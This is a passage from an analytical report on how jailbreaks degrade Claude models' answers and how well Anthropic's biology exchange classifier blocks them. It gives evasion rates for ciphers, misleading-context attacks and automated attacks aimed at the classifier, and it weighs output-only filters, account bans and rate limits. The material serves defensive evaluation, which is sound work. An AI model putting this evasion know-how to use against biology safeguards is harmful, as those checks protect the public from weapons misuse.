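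| VCT (virology) | 47.9 | 32.7 | 71.9 | 67.4 |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 53.7 | 37.5 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| CloningScenarios (DNA cloning) | 57.6 | 39.7 | 97.0 | 73.2 |

On average, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy and Opus 4.6 lost 7.7%. Most of Opus's loss comes from CloningScenarios, and without that benchmark its average loss would be 3.5%. The normal scores on CloningScenarios are all multiples of 1/33, so it apparently has only 33 questions, and a single question changes a score by three percentage points.

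How well the jailbroken model still performs also matters more to an attacker than the percentage of performance lost. Jailbroken Opus 4.6 did better on every benchmark than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. Even if jailbreaking the newest model loses some performance, an attacker may still get better answers from it than from an older model with no safeguards.

More capable models seem to lose less performance mainly because they are better at decoding. Zhu and colleagues audited GPQA transcripts from three models and found that decoding success correlated strongly with answering the question correctly ($r = 0.79$). Opus 4.5 could read ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Heavier disguises still do more damage, as the jailbreak tax argument holds: the loss rose with the number of tokens a jailbreak added to the prompt, with a rank correlation of 0.69. But newer models can handle disguises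 that would have ruined an older model's answers.

Jailbreaks reduced accuracy more on reasoning tasks than on recall tasks. Averaged over all the models, the loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on WMDP. Letting a model reason first raises its normal accuracy by 25 points on GPQA Diamond, but by only about one point on WMDP. Zhu and colleagues call this pattern suggestive because they used only five benchmarks.

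Nikolić and colleagues found that the accuracy lost to jailbreaks did not shrink in larger models or grow on harder questions. The largest model they tested was Llama 3.1 405B. Most of their jailbreaks did not use a cipher, and a model's skill at decoding probably matters less for those attacks.

### What multiple-choice questions leave out

Zhu and colleagues studied one family of models and used harmless questions in place of dangerous ones. The multiple-choice format may also understate how much jailbreaks reduce the model's performance, because the final answer need only be a letter. Instructions for making a weapon are long, and the model would have to disguise all of them to get past an output-only filter. Only eight of the 28 jailbreaks are listed as disguising the output.

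Jailbreaks reduced performance more in a preliminary test where the model worked as an agent, using tools over many turns to finish open-ended biology tasks. Zhu and colleagues tried nine jailbreaks on a version of Opus 4.6 that does not refuse requests. Its score fell by 40% on average, compared with 8–15% on the question sets. One jailbreak lowered the score by only 1.7%, and another lowered it by 75.6%.

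The agent also wrote in code for only 27.5% to 76.5% of its turns, depending on the cipher. A filter that reads the whole exchange would have seen the other turns in plain text, so the 40% figure describes an agent that was only partly disguised. The loss might be larger for an agent that stayed in code throughout, and smaller for an attack designed for agents.

Small losses can add up over a long project. In the toy model by Sharma and colleagues, a novice has to get 50 steps right. Lowering the chance of success at each step by 7.7% would lower the chance of finishing by about 98%, since $0.923^{50}\approx 0.018$. A real attacker could recover much of this by asking the same question several times and comparing the answers. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers not count on the tax when arguing that a model is safe to release. That seems right, because the attacker chooses the model,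 the task and the attack, and the size of the tax depends on all three.

### How the jailbreaks fared against the deployed classifier

Anthropic's deployed biology exchange classifier blocked most of the 28 jailbreaks nearly every time, including some that barely reduced the quality of the models' answers. Zhu and colleagues applied each jailbreak to 25 harmful biology prompts, sampled answers from Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and scored the exchanges with the classifier.

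Some jailbreaks still evaded the classifier. One complex cipher did so in 52–92% of cases and reduced the model's capability by about a third. An answer whose rubric score fell by the same proportion would still pass in Anthropic's bounty programme, which requires half the score of an unguarded model. A jailbreak that relies on a misleading context evaded the classifier 84% of the time on two of the three models and reduced capability by 10–14%. An automated attack aimed at the classifier itself evaded it in 92–100% of cases and reduced capability by less than 5%.

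These rates overstate success in one respect. An attack counts as evading the classifier if the exchange isn't blocked, even if the answer is useless. For example, a model that misreads a cipher and replies with nonsense would add to the evasion rate.

In other respects, the test may make the classifier look more robust than it is. With 25 prompts, even a jailbreak that never got past the classifier could have a true evasion rate of up to 11%. Many of the jailbreaks also came from Anthropic's bounty programme, so the company had a chance to train against them.

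### Disguised answers and misled classifiers

The pattern fits the theory that reading the prompt helps a classifier recognize disguised content but also exposes it to text written to mislead it.

The jailbreak tax, a loss in answer quality, arises when an attack makes the main model's work harder. An attack that affects only the classifier's judgment can leave the question and answer in ordinary language, so the model has nothing to decode. Zhu and colleagues also found that versions of the automated attack with lower classifier scores did no more damage to the answers than versions with higher scores. A stronger filter therefore does not necessarily force attackers to accept worse answers.

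### The case for keeping an output-only filter

Misleading text in the prompt does not directly reach an output-only filter, which works best on plain-language answers. To get past both filters, an attacker would have to mislead the exchange classifier and disguise the answer. The disguise would bring back some of the jailbreak tax and give the exchange classifier something more to detect.

In the 2025 filter-removal test, adding an output-only classifier stopped three quarters of the attacks that had passed the input classifier. If it stopped the same share here, an attack with a 96% evasion rate would get through 24% of the time. This estimate is rough because the 2025 system was far stricter than a commercial one and the attacks were different. Two classifiers with similar training may also make the same mistakes, and attackers could adapt to the pair.

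The second filter would also have drawbacks. If the developer wants to keep the refusal rate at 0.1%, the two filters have to share that allowance, so each needs a higher threshold and will miss some attacks it would have caught alone. The second filter would also use more compute, because it would have to process every response. Under the illustrative assumptions used earlier, the output-only classifier accounts for a quarter of the two-filter system's compute. Even if newer models cut the classifier's compute to a third of what it was, it would add about 8 to the production system's 3.5 on the same scale, more than tripling the compute used for filtering. The total would still be only about an eighth of what the two-filter system used.

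Cunningham and colleagues considered this combination but did not test it. The linear probe they added later is no substitute, because the activations it reads depend on the prompt. Anthropic could easily test the idea by removing the prompts from the exchanges that Zhu and colleagues collected and scoring the answers with an output-only classifier. Until someone runs this test, the argument for a second filter is good but unproven. It is strongest for subjects such as biological weapons, where a single detailed answer can do a lot of harm. A developer could limit the drawbacks by running the filter only on responses about those subjects.

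### Watching accounts as well as exchanges

Attackers can learn from each block and try again. *Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* (2025) describes an input filter that rejected 88% of malicious requests on the first attempt. The attacking program used the refusals to improve its prompts, and every attack that succeeded did so within five rounds.

Suppose an attack evades the classifier 5% of the time. An attacker who can try 100 times has a 99% chance of getting at least one answer. If the developer closes the account at the third block, the chance falls to $1-0.95^3\approx 14\%$. Closing accounts does much less against an attack that works 95% of the time. Even an attacker who needs 50 separate answers will get them all before the third block about half the time. Closing accounts is therefore most useful while an attacker is still developing a method.

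They also affect honest users. At the production system's refusal rate of 0.05%, an average user would reach a third refusal after about 6,000 requests. A chemist who has one request in 20 refused would reach a third after about 60. A developer would need to review such accounts before closing them, at least for users who work in a sensitive field.

Rate limits apply equally to everyone, but they most hinder attackers who need many attempts. Red-teamers sent 198,000 queries in the last of Anthropic's campaigns. With a limit of, say, 500 requests a day, one account would need more than a year to send that many, but 100 accounts could do it in four days. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026), which concerns attacks on classifiers in general, notes that any defence that works account by account has the same weakness.

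Anthropic already looks beyond single exchanges to find universal jailbreaks that get past its live filters. *Activating ASL3 protections* describes classifiers that review conversations afterwards, a bounty programme and threat-intelligence partnerships for this purpose. OpenAI also bans accounts over dangerous biology requests, according to Digital Trends' *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots*.

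Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, reports that Anthropic restricted suspicious accounts to older, weaker models such as Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, a step between monitoring an account and closing it. Measurements by Zhu and colleagues further support this policy, because weaker models know less to begin with and also lose more performance when jailbroken. On GPQA Diamond, jailbroken Haiku 4.5 averaged 39.1%, less than half the score of jailbroken Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking.

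Account records can also help against the mosaic attacks described earlier. *Magnet* (2026) argues that developers should track what a user gradually gets the system to produce across sessions. But this requires knowing which sessions belong to the same person. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude thwarted bioweapon research from state-sponsored actors* reports that after Anthropic banned one group's accounts, the same people repeatedly tried to return through services that keep no record of conversations.
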